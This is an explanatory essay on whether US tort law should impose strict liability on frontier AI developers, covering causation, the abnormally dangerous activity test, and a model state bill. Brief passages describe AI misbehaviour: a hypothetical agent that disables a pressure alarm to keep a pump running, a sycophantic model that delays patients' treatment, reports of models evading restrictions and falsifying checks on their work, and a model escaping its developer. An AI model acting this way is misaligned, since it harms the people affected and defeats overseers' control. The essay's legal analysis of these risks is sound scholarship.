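# Strict liability for advanced AI and the causation requirement it leaves in place

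## What a claimant has to prove, and what strict liability takes away

Proposals for strict liability for advanced AI would make companies that build and release the most capable AI systems pay for the harm those systems cause, however careful the companies had been. Some scholars, campaigners and legislators want American law to treat building and releasing these systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes blasting with explosives. Injured people would still have to prove that the AI system caused their injury, but no longer that the company had been careless.

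The rule would be part of tort law, which lets people who have been harmed sue whoever wrongfully caused the harm. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed its main principles case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes its purposes as compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and sometimes punishing it.

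For now, a person injured by an AI system would most likely sue for negligence, which makes a defendant liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

### The elements of a negligence claim

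A claimant in negligence has to establish five things, which lawyers call the elements of the claim:

- duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care, as every motorist does to pedestrians and other drivers;
- breach: the defendant fell short of that duty, for instance by looking at a phone instead of the road;
- factual cause: the injury would not have happened without the breach;
- scope of liability, which many courts call proximate cause: the injury was of a kind that made the conduct risky in the first place;
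- damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises.

Factual cause and scope of liability are easy to confuse because the older name for scope of liability contains the word "cause". *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) illustrates the difference with an 1899 case in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. At a lower speed the streetcar would have missed the tree, so the speeding was a factual cause of the accident. But a tree can fall anywhere along a route, so a fast streetcar is no more likely to be hit than a slow one, and the court declined to blame the accident on the speed.

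The duty and damage requirements also rule out some claims. Courts are wary of negligence suits over purely financial loss. In Ramakrishnan's example, a careless developer releases a model that works as a sales agent, and the model defrauds a customer. The customer has no negligence claim under present doctrine, because the duty to protect others from economic loss exists only in narrow circumstances.

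### The but-for test and the standard of proof

Courts usually decide factual cause by the but-for test, in which they consider whether the injury would still have occurred without the defendant's act. If it would, the act was not a cause. The act need not be the only cause, or even the main one. Gold, Green and Sanders (2016), in *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation*, a teaching module for law students, point out that if a couple has a child who, twenty years later, is piloting a plane when it crashes, their decision to have the child is a factual cause of the crash. Nobody would sue the parents, because a claim against them would fail on other elements.

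The test has one standard exception. Two campers each carelessly start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire passes the test, because the house would have burned down without it, so courts make an exception and treat both as factual causes. Gold and colleagues extend this reasoning to poisons. If five doses are enough to make a person ill and six polluters supply one dose each, they count all six doses as causes, even though removing any one would have changed nothing.

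In a civil case, the claimant must prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. If the evidence of carelessness is overwhelming but the probability of causation is only forty per cent, the claimant ordinarily recovers nothing. To prove causation, the claimant must persuade the court that the injury probably would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Evidence that the conduct made the injury more likely is not normally enough.

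### What strict liability removes

Strict liability is liability for harm one has caused, whether or not one was careless, so the claimant does not have to prove breach. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts often adopt. The current text, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces, makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity strictly liable for physical harm "resulting from the activity", so the claimant must still prove causation. An activity counts as abnormally dangerous, roughly, if it is uncommon and stays highly risky even when everyone takes care.

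Under strict liability, a blaster who took every precaution still pays for a wall that the blast cracked. But if frost cracked the wall, the blaster owes nothing for it, even if the blasting was reckless.

Maine's courts dealt with a dispute of this sort in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), reproduced in full in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*. Between October 2004 and August 2005, a contractor set off more than a hundred blasts for a bridge project, the nearest about 100 feet from a family's house. In the spring of 2005, the family found that the middle of the basement floor had dropped by as much as three inches and that new cracks ran across it. Six blasts had slightly exceeded a federal guideline for vibration. But the house was over seventy years old, and the family's own expert agreed that foundations in Maine commonly crack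 over the years from settlement, temperature and ground water.

The trial judge ended the case without a trial. He rejected the strict liability claim because Maine still required proof of negligence in blasting cases. He saw enough evidence of carelessness for a trial, but he rejected the negligence claim too because he saw too little evidence that the blasting had caused the damage. Dropping the fault requirement would not, by itself, have saved the family's case.

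Maine's highest court reversed him on both points. It adopted strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, "although causation must still be proved", and then reviewed the evidence of causation. The contractor had surveyed the house before the work began and one of the sons had filmed it, so there was a record of its earlier condition. The damage appeared after the strongest vibrations. The expert thought that blasting could have caused it. The usual natural causes take years to do what had happened here in months. The court held that a jury could find for the family on these facts taken together, and it sent the case back for a jury to decide what had cracked the floor.

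The majority dropped the fault requirement because it thought people who create a substantial risk of severe harm for their own gain should bear its costs. Careful blasting can still do damage, and the judges thought it wrong to make an unlucky neighbour pay for it. Two judges dissented from the new rule, arguing that the family could recover under the old one if it proved its case. The chief justice added that businesses and insurers had relied on the old rule for fifty years. The court counted at least forty-one states that had already adopted some form of strict liability for blasting.

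Strict liability removes the need to prove breach, and so also the need to prove the breach-to-harm link. In negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the defendant was careless and caused it. Ben-Shahar borrows an example about a stadium whose fence should be ten feet high but is only nine. If a ball clears the fence at nine and a half feet and hurts a passer-by, the owner is liable because a proper fence would have stopped it. A ball that crosses at twelve feet would have cleared a proper fence too, so the owner is not liable for it in negligence. If running a stadium carried strict liability, the passer-by would only have to show that the ball came from the stadium.

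### Products liability

Lawyers also use "strict" for products liability, the law on injuries from goods that a business has sold. The claimant need not prove that the seller was careless, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The Maine Legislature's *Liability* (1973) makes a seller liable even if it took "all possible care", but only for goods in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. The family in the blasting case did not have to prove that the explosives were defective.

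The defect requirement reintroduces much of negligence. One common test for a defective design weighs its risks against its usefulness, and Ramakrishnan regards this test, like the one for inadequate warnings, as quite close in content to negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) likewise describes products liability as a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies from state to state.

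Courts have not resolved whether an AI model is a product. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but the ruling came early in the case, which later settled. Even if other courts follow, products liability covers only goods that someone has sold or distributed. It would not cover a model that a thief copies from its developer's servers, or one that the developer uses only in-house. Liability for the activity of developing advanced AI could cover harm from both, as well as harm from a released model with no identifiable defect.

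### General and specific causation

Cause is easiest to prove when an injury is sudden and has one plausible explanation. Gold and colleagues give the example of a passenger in a car that hits a tree. If she climbs out with a broken arm, the crash caused it, but if she develops lung cancer years later, the crash is only one of many possible causes, and it may be impossible to establish which one was responsible. Diseases usually have several possible causes and often appear decades after exposure, which leaves time for other causes to act.

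For such cases courts divide factual causation into general and specific causation. General causation means that something can cause a kind of harm, and researchers usually show it by comparing groups of people. Specific causation means that it caused this claimant's harm. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for American judges, illustrates the difference with early research on smoking. Richard Doll and Bradford Hill found that people who smoked ten to twenty cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. Their figures could not show which of the smokers with lung cancer would have avoided it had they never smoked. Green and colleagues write that applying group results to one person goes beyond what epidemiology can do, although courts have developed a body of law that does so on the basis of probabilities.

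Sometimes a claimant can prove causation with group evidence and a few personal facts. In 1910 the city of Rochester, New York, carelessly let sewage-tainted water into part of its drinking supply. A man who worked a block from the contaminated spot, and drank the water there every day, caught typhoid. The city argued that he had to rule out every other source of typhoid, such as milk, shellfish, flies and infected streetcar passengers. New York's highest court disagreed in 1919. The city had recorded 223 cases in 1910, 180 of them between August and November, and at least 58 other people who drank the water in that district had fallen ill. The court held that a jury could reasonably infer from this evidence that the water caused his illness. His case was unusually strong, though, because the outbreak was sharp, the area was small, and the place and time of his exposure were known.

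A few diseases have only one known cause, so proof of the disease is nearly enough to prove causation. At the other extreme, an agent slightly increases the incidence of a common illness. Public health regulators can act on evidence of that increase because they need only general causation, meaning that the agent can cause the illness. A claimant in tort must also prove specific causation, meaning that the agent caused the claimant's own illness.

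### Developers, deployers and dispositions

A developer trains and releases an AI model, and a deployer uses it in a product or business. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expected a handful of model developers to supply many intermediary firms with AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own. They warned that a single model's failure could then appear in many applications at once.

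A model often carries a disposition from one application to the next, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as flattering users or hiding mistakes. Suppose a model tends to work around obstacles to its assigned tasks, and a water company uses it to keep the pumps running. One night the model switches off a pressure alarm that keeps stopping a pump, a main bursts, and a street of houses floods. The company's logs record the command, and the pump would have stopped if the alarm had stayed on. Strict liability would remove the need to prove what a careful developer would have done differently, which might be the householders' hardest task in a negligence claim.

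Suppose that another model agrees with its users slightly too readily. When people describe a symptom and say it is probably nothing, the model goes along with them. Most of them are right and lose nothing, but a few put off seeing a doctor and start treatment some months late. A large enough study might establish general causation, meaning that the model delays treatment in some cases. Each patient would still have to show that they would have gone sooner after a franker answer, which is hard because many people put off seeing a doctor even without using AI. Strict liability does little for these patients, because it removes the need to prove carelessness and their difficulty is proving that the model caused their own delay.

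Some victims may never even learn that AI played a part in harming them. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login.

The flooded houses are a traceable harm, meaning that a claimant can prove to the court's standard that a particular model caused it. Most of the late diagnoses probably are not traceable, although the model caused some of them. The main question about strict liability for AI is therefore how much of the harm a rule can cover if it requires proof of causation but not of fault.

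## Whether advanced AI fits the legal test for an abnormally dangerous activity

Strict liability of this kind covers only activities that a court or legislature has classed as abnormally dangerous. To decide which activities qualify, American courts use a test that grew out of an English dispute over a flooded coal mine.

### From Rylands v Fletcher to the Restatements

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made John Rylands pay for flooding Thomas Fletcher's mines even though Rylands had not been at fault. Water from a reservoir he had built on his land had burst through an abandoned mine shaft into the nearby mines. Under the rule judges drew from the case, people are strictly liable if they bring onto their land something that would be dangerous if it escaped, and if this is a "non-natural" use of the land. Steven Shavell (2018) explains in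 *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that English judges have mostly understood a non-natural use as one that creates an unusually high risk.

In 1938, the first Restatement of Torts added a requirement to American law by excluding activities in common use from strict liability. Shavell found no basis for this in earlier law. He concludes that the Restatement's advisers devised it and suspects they wanted a convenient way to keep strict liability narrow.

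In the Second Restatement (1977), section 519(1) sets out the rule that care is no defence, and section 519(2) confines liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Section 520 gives judges six factors to weigh, which Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies to AI:

- whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to people or property;
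- whether the harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The Third Restatement (2010) replaced the six factors with two conditions, both of which an activity must meet. Under section 20, it must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's value to the community is no longer a separate factor. That change favours claimants in AI cases, since a developer could otherwise cite the great benefits of almost any widely used model.

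### The leaking tank car

*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) is the best-known refusal to extend the category. In January 1979 the chemical company American Cyanamid shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, by rail from Louisiana. The tank car leaked in a rail yard just south of Chicago. The authorities evacuated nearby homes, and the clean-up cost the railroad that ran the yard nearly a million dollars. The railroad sued, arguing that anyone who ships such a chemical through a city should be strictly liable. The trial judge agreed, but the federal appeals court in Chicago reversed the ruling and required the railroad to prove negligence.

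Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the car leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it properly, not because of anything about acrylonitrile itself. Reasonable care would have prevented the accident, and negligence law already gives people a reason to take care. In his view, strict liability is useful when care is not enough and the only way to reduce accidents is to move the activity, change it or do less of it. Posner doubted the railroad's view that trains could avoid cities, because the main lines run through them and a longer route might cause more accidents than it prevented.

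Posner also distinguished transporting a chemical from making and shipping it. A manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity, he wrote, merely because its product becomes dangerous when someone handles or uses it after it leaves the premises. An AI developer could make the same argument about a model that does harm in a customer's hands. It could also argue that a harmful model, like a leaking tank car, is a sign that somebody was careless, so negligence law can deal with it. To overcome that argument, a claimant would have to show that models behave dangerously even when developers train and test them as well as anyone knows how.

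Shavell draws a different lesson from rail transport. A railroad's safety depends on how it trains its staff, secures couplings, seals tank cars, chooses routes and replaces old equipment. No court can check all these precautions after an accident, so a negligent railroad may escape liability for neglecting the ones the court never examines. A strictly liable railroad pays for the accident anyway, so it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. AI developers also make many safety decisions that outsiders cannot easily assess, such as which training data to use and how long to test.

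### Which activity is dangerous

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. He made the proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he has since retitled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. In a magazine essay, *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, he compares frontier AI to blasting and keeping a pet tiger. But "AI" covers several activities, and a court might classify them differently.

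Training a model endangers outsiders mainly through what happens afterwards, when the developer uses the model in-house, releases it, or has a copy stolen. In-house use is probably the closest match to the traditional category. According to Ramakrishnan, developers use their most powerful models internally, chiefly to speed up AI research. He cites a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which companies described models that got round restrictions and falsified checks on their own work. He also mentions the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a frontier AI company and causing mischief outside. Such a case resembles the reservoir in Rylands, because a company keeps something dangerous on its premises and it escapes and harms people who had no part in the activity.

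Releasing a model is harder to fit into the category. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to businesses that sell dangerous things, rather than to the people who use them. In a 1985 case about a gun manufacturer, Oregon's highest court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity itself. A comment in the Third Restatement attributes the danger of guns to their improper use, not their sale. This reasoning would protect a developer whose model helps a criminal, but it gives less protection to the developer of an agent that attacks a computer system without being told to, because no user has misused anything.

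Deployment covers too many uses for a single answer. Henson's test case is a widely used tool that predicts which patients need extra care, and it favoured White patients over Black ones. She argues that its use may be abnormally dangerous, though she would not extend strict liability to every injury that involves AI. The example is difficult for her argument because a hospital can test such a tool for bias before relying on it. A court that followed Posner would probably treat the bias as a failure to take reasonable care.

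Zachary Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects to any rule that treats AI as a single activity, because an AI treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. He adds that no theory of tort law could justify one system of liability for AI and another for everything else. Both objections count against strict liability for all AI harms, but neither Weil nor Henson proposes that. A court that applied section 20 to frontier models would use the same test for AI as for explosives. Henderson also accepts that an AI activity with the potential for catastrophe may need its own legislation. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also reject a single rule, and would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the use and the type of harm.

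### Whether care could remove the risk

Under section 20, the risk must remain highly significant even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks advanced AI probably meets this condition, because reasonable care may not prevent catastrophic misuse or misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. He expects this point to be controversial and acknowledges that applying existing doctrine mechanically would probably not produce this result. He writes that a court would be making "a substantial doctrinal innovation" if it called any software project abnormally dangerous.

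An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, cited this concession as evidence that advanced AI was very unlikely to qualify. Weil replied that the essay had misread him. He had written that judges who are persuaded by the evidence of a significant risk of human extinction should recognise the activity as abnormally dangerous, because extending the category in this way would fit its purpose.

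The forum essay gives three reasons for not classing AI with blasting and wild animals. Those activities had already proved dangerous when courts imposed strict liability, whereas no AI system had caused a global catastrophe. Experts and the public agree that explosives are dangerous, but they do not agree that AI could be catastrophic. And people who blast do so mainly for their own benefit, while advanced AI could benefit society enormously.

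Section 20 requires none of these, though a judge might find any of them persuasive. A risk can be highly significant before it has produced a disaster. Henson compares AI with nuclear energy, which the law treated as abnormally dangerous when it was new and poorly understood. The comparison is imperfect because the atomic bomb had already shown what a nuclear explosion could do. Disagreement among experts is a more serious obstacle, since the claimant has to prove that the risk exists. But the harm need not be a global catastrophe. A cyberattack that shut down a hospital would cause enough physical harm if patients died. Ramakrishnan reports that one of Anthropic's recent models found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers.

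Henson and Weil both stress that developers cannot predict what their models will do. The risk can still be foreseeable, as the test requires, if the developer only has to foresee the general kind of harm. A blaster knows that the vibrations may crack a wall without knowing which wall. Similarly, a developer may know that an agent with access to a computer network could damage that network, without knowing how or when.

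Misuse is harder to fit within the test, which assumes that everyone takes reasonable care. A criminal who uses a model to design a weapon is not taking reasonable care, and if everyone did, that risk would vanish, however dangerous the model. Weil counts misuse among the risks that care may not remove, but he would have to persuade a court to consider only the care taken by the developer, or by people who act in good faith. Misalignment does not raise this problem, because a model may malfunction even when its developer, deployer and users have all been careful.

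### Whether AI is too common

Weil wrote in 2024 that training and deploying frontier models were clearly not activities of common usage, because they require enormous computing resources. That is still a good argument about training. Ramakrishnan describes a frontier dominated by a few companies that are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars. But OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so a court could easily find that the use of AI systems is now common.

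The Third Restatement's comments weaken the argument about training. An activity is common if a large fraction of the people in a community engage in it, as with driving. It may also be common if only one company engages in it but it is pervasive in the community. Shavell's examples are electricity and natural gas transmission, because the wires and pipes are everywhere. A developer could argue that its models are just as pervasive. The claimant might answer that the wires bring the danger into every street, while the danger of an unreleased model comes from a few data centres that most people never encounter.

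Courts have interpreted "common" broadly. Shavell lists decisions that apply the term to operating a dam, irrigating crops, storing petroleum and displaying fireworks. Courts have disagreed about spraying pesticides.

Ramakrishnan expects the case for strict liability to weaken as more developers, including some outside the United States, build models with dangerous capabilities. He quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source models from China would match the company's newest hacking capabilities within a year and a half. If Clark is right, releasing such a model might qualify as abnormally dangerous when only one company does it but not once twenty do, even though twenty releases would create more danger.

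Shavell thinks the law should drop the condition that the activity be uncommon. Suppose a blasting firm can train its workers better, and the training costs less than the damages it would save. If the firm is strictly liable, it will pay for the training no matter how many other firms do blasting. Strict liability should have the same effect on every firm in the same position, so it prevents more accidents when the activity is common. American law exempts common activities, so it imposes strict liability on the few people who keep poisonous snakes but not on the millions of drivers who endanger cyclists.

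Posner and others have defended the condition that an activity be uncommon by arguing that common activities are probably valuable, so strict liability would do little to reduce them. Shavell replies that people can drive somewhat less without giving up driving, and that strict liability also encourages precautions. He looked for a similar condition in the law of many other countries, including England, France, Germany, Japan and Brazil, and found none. In 1993 the House of Lords rejected a claim against a tannery that had polluted a city's water supply, because the tannery could not have foreseen the pollution. But it added that storing large quantities of chemicals was an almost classic non-natural use of land, even though tanneries commonly did it.

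Henson would likewise remove common usage from the test for AI, along with the factor about place, which has little meaning for software that people can use anywhere. An American judge who finds these arguments convincing may still have to apply the test as it stands.

### Misuse and benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan's main objection is to the effects of strict liability, and it would remain even if AI met every condition of the legal test. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner can break into a digital wallet and steal its contents. In his second example, a model makes it easier to send emails, and a criminal uses it to spread malicious software. Neither crime would have happened in the same way without the model involved, but he thinks it implausible that the developer should pay merely because it released something useful.

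In another of his examples, a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis as a result. Making the original developer pay might discourage it from supplying models to universities at all. The developer of a narrow model, such as one that drives cars, can foresee most of the ways others might misuse or modify it. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so its developer would find the risks much harder to predict or insure.

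The economic argument behind these examples is that a strictly liable company pays for all the harm from its activity but collects only part of the benefit. A patient may gain far more from a correct diagnosis than the developer earns from the conversation. The developer may therefore make the model refuse questions it ought to answer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm, it may prefer a model that gives too little information, even though most people who ask have good reasons.

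Shavell would solve the problem with a subsidy. Suppose each blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and brings $1,000 of benefit to people who do not pay for it. The firm should bear a net cost of $4,000. Under strict liability it bears $5,000, so it blasts too little. Under negligence, a careful firm bears nothing, so it blasts too much. Strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy brings the firm's net cost to $4,000. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) makes the same proposal for AI, suggesting grants, tax credits or prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit other people.

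Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate such a subsidy for a technology with so many uses. Even a generous grant would not change a developer's decision about whether its model should give a particular answer, because the developer would receive the grant either way and would pay damages only if the model answered. The subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances. His objection is strong against liability for ordinary conversations but much weaker for a model that escapes from its developer's computers, since nobody else benefits from the escape and the developer does not have to restrict useful answers to prevent it.

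Supporters of strict liability can avoid many of these problems by confining it to dangerous capabilities. They might include designing new pathogens but leave out sending emails. Ramakrishnan replies that the boundary would be hard to draw. If a model that can attack a power grid on its own is abnormally dangerous, a court would still have to decide whether the same is true of a model that only finds flaws in sophisticated code, or one that finds them in simple code. Finding flaws may help defenders repair their systems. He thinks a court could draw these distinctions only by weighing risks against benefits, which it would do more openly in a negligence case.

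### Harm too large for the developer to pay

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives a weak incentive to prevent harm so large that it would bankrupt the developer. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 per cent risk of causing $200 billion of harm and can reduce the risk by adopting one of three safety regimes. The developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion. The table shows the totals calculated from his figures.

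| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus developer's expected loss | Cost plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer that considered only its own finances would choose the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is much better for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a reason to do more, because a careful developer may escape liability. On his figures, this works if courts require the advanced regime, because the developer would pay $50 million to avoid liability rather than accept an expected $60 million under the basic one. It fails if courts require the comprehensive regime, because $200 million is far more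 than the $60 million the developer would expect to lose by being negligent. In this example, negligence therefore does better than strict liability only when the required precautions are fairly cheap for the developer.

### Whether negligence can reach the decision to release

Economists distinguish the level of care, which is how carefully people do something, from the level of activity, which is how much of it they do. In Shavell's example, driving carefully takes $50 worth of effort per trip, and each trip still creates an expected $70 of harm to other people. A trip worth $100 to the driver is therefore not worth its total cost of $120. Under negligence, the careful driver makes the trip anyway because other people bear the $70. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for that harm too, and so stays at home.

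Weil applied this distinction to AI in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes. Weil argues that courts in negligence cases look for a precaution the defendant should have taken. If a model behaves dangerously in a way that current science can neither predict nor prevent, no such precaution exists and a negligence claim fails. The developer's real mistake may have been to build or release the model at all, but on Weil's account negligence does not cover that choice.

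Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In a 2014 case, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a passer-by hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes refuse to consider such claims, and would refuse one against a driver for taking a longer route to enjoy the view. But society accepts ordinary driving, and he doubts that judges or juries would be as tolerant of a company that released a model it could not control. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible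 to predict or prevent. The developers had argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

His examples show that Weil's claim is too broad, because a decision to release a model can be negligent, but they don't show that this will happen often. The Third Restatement's comments describe negligence claims against an entire activity as uncommon, and a drug that nobody should take is an unusually clear case. A more typical model might bring large benefits and still injure some people after its developer had taken every reasonable precaution. Releasing it would not be negligent, so those people would recover nothing from the developer unless strict liability applied and they proved causation. Ramakrishnan thinks the benefits to everyone else may justify leaving the injured people to bear their losses. In the tank car case, Posner reasoned that strict liability is most useful when a danger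 persists despite every reasonable precaution, which favors holding the developer liable.

Some opponents of strict liability would still make negligence easier to prove. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The forum essay would go further and require the developer to prove that it was not at fault. Either change would help people whose main difficulty is finding out how the developer trained and tested its model, but neither would make a developer pay if it had shown that it was careful.

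These limits apply to courts working from the Restatements. A legislature can impose strict liability for certain AI systems or capabilities whether or not they are in common usage, and it can decide which companies and kinds of harm the rule covers.

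## What the current proposals would make developers pay for

By December 2026, American campaigners and legislators had drafted several laws to make AI companies pay for harm their systems cause. Of those discussed here, only the proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would declare AI development abnormally dangerous. Most of the others would hold companies liable only if they were careless or their product was defective, even when people describe these proposals as strict. All of them appear to require the claimant to prove that an AI system caused the harm, though two make this easier to prove in narrow circumstances.

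### The model ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill, a template that any state legislature can adopt. Section 5(a) declares the development, training and release of a frontier AI model to be an abnormally dangerous activity. In a state that passed the bill, a claimant would not have to persuade a judge that AI meets the Restatement's conditions. The bill's findings also avoid the dispute over common usage, because they cite the small number of companies that develop frontier models and do not mention how many people use them.

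Under section 5(b), a frontier developer is strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model". The claimant does not have to prove negligence or a defect. The clause does not require the developer to have sold or released the model, so it appears to cover a catastrophe the model causes while the developer is using it in-house.

Section 4(b) adds that a developer cannot defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Without this clause, a developer might dispute the scope of its liability by arguing that the model's unforeseen behaviour broke the legal connection between the company and the injury. The clause applies only once somebody has shown that the model caused the harm, so it does not help a claimant who cannot prove factual cause.

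The bill covers four kinds of catastrophic harm:

- the death of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

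These thresholds exclude most of the injuries that people sue over. If an AI agent bursts a water main and floods one street, the householders would almost certainly have to rely on negligence or products liability, even with excellent evidence of what happened. Purely financial losses probably don't count towards the billion dollars, because the clause refers to damage to property. The infrastructure clause has no minimum number of victims, so a single cyberattack on a power grid might satisfy it without killing anyone.

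### The twelve-month count

The 100 deaths or 500 injuries can come from a single event or from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any twelve-month period, so separate accidents can add up. Suppose a model that sets drug doses gives a fatal overdose to one patient in each of 100 hospitals. If each hospital's records show the model's instruction and the patient's death, the families can combine their cases to reach the threshold.

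The count works much less well when deaths are hard to trace. Take the model that agrees too readily with users who say that a symptom is probably nothing. Suppose it causes 300 deaths in a year by delaying treatment, but there is only enough evidence to prove 20 of them. If a court counts only proved deaths, the harm does not qualify as catastrophic under the bill, and the families of those 20 people recover nothing under it, even though they have proved that the model caused their relatives' deaths. To recover, each family would also have to prove that the model caused at least 99 other deaths.

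A court could read the definition more generously. It requires harm that "results in" 100 deaths, but does not expressly require anyone to identify the dead. A judge might therefore accept a study estimating that the model caused about 300 extra deaths among its users. The 20 families would then recover, but the other 280 would not, because each would still lack proof of specific causation. The bill does not settle which reading is right, create a presumption of causation, or lower the standard of proof.

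The generous reading would matter most to a state's attorney general, who can sue under section 7 for civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap in infrastructure cases. But section 5 imposes liability without forbidding anything, so it is unclear what counts as a "violation" of it. If 300 deaths counted as one violation, a penalty capped at $5 million would be trivial for a frontier developer.

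The count also keeps companies separate. If two unrelated developers' models each cause 60 deaths in a year, neither company reaches 100.

Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm can sue, alone or as a member of a class. A class action would at least let families share the cost of proving the total. Plaintiffs have six years from when they discover the injury, or should have discovered it, not from when they learn its cause. That is ample time after a sudden disaster, but a patient may know about a late diagnosis for years before suspecting that a chatbot contributed to it.

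### Joint liability, open weights and exemptions

Several companies may have worked on the model that causes the harm. One might train a base model, and another might train it further into a capable hacking agent. Section 5(c) makes all the frontier developers in this "chain of development" jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the full damages from any of them. The company that pays can then recover from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. The chain excludes a developer whose contribution was so remote that no reasonable judge or jury could call it a proximate cause.

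Under joint liability, victims don't have to divide the harm between the base model and the later training, and they are protected if one of the companies goes bankrupt. But they still have to identify the model. A victim who can show only that an unknown AI agent broke into a hospital's computers does not know which chain of companies to sue.

Section 5(d) sets a separate rule for developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with suitable hardware can use the weights to run the model. For five years after release, the developer is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the weights or from any model that others derive from them. If a criminal group strips out the safeguards and uses the model to make a pathogen, the original developer may have to pay.

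The foreseeability requirement makes this rule narrower than section 5(b), which has neither that requirement nor a time limit. A court could equally decide that section 5(b) still covers an open model in its sixth year or that the specific rule replaces the general one. Section 5(d) adds to the doubt by referring to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never properly defines.

Section 6 exempts everyone outside the chain of frontier developers, including deployers, businesses that build a model into their own products, distributors, cloud providers, ordinary users and accredited universities. The exemption does not cover a company under common control with the developer. It applies only to claims under this bill, so a hospital that used a model carelessly could still face a negligence claim. The bill also voids contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability on to its customers.

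Ramakrishnan's objection about the university that carelessly adapts a medical model therefore applies here, at least to catastrophes. The original developer would be strictly liable for the university's mistake. The university would be liable only if someone proved it was negligent or had a claim against it under another law.

### Which developers and models the bill covers

The definition of a frontier developer includes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the total computation used in training. The figure appears in square brackets so that each legislature can choose its own. A company qualifies if it has conducted a training run above the threshold and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The definition of a frontier model has no computing threshold. It covers any model that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and can cause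 catastrophic harm.

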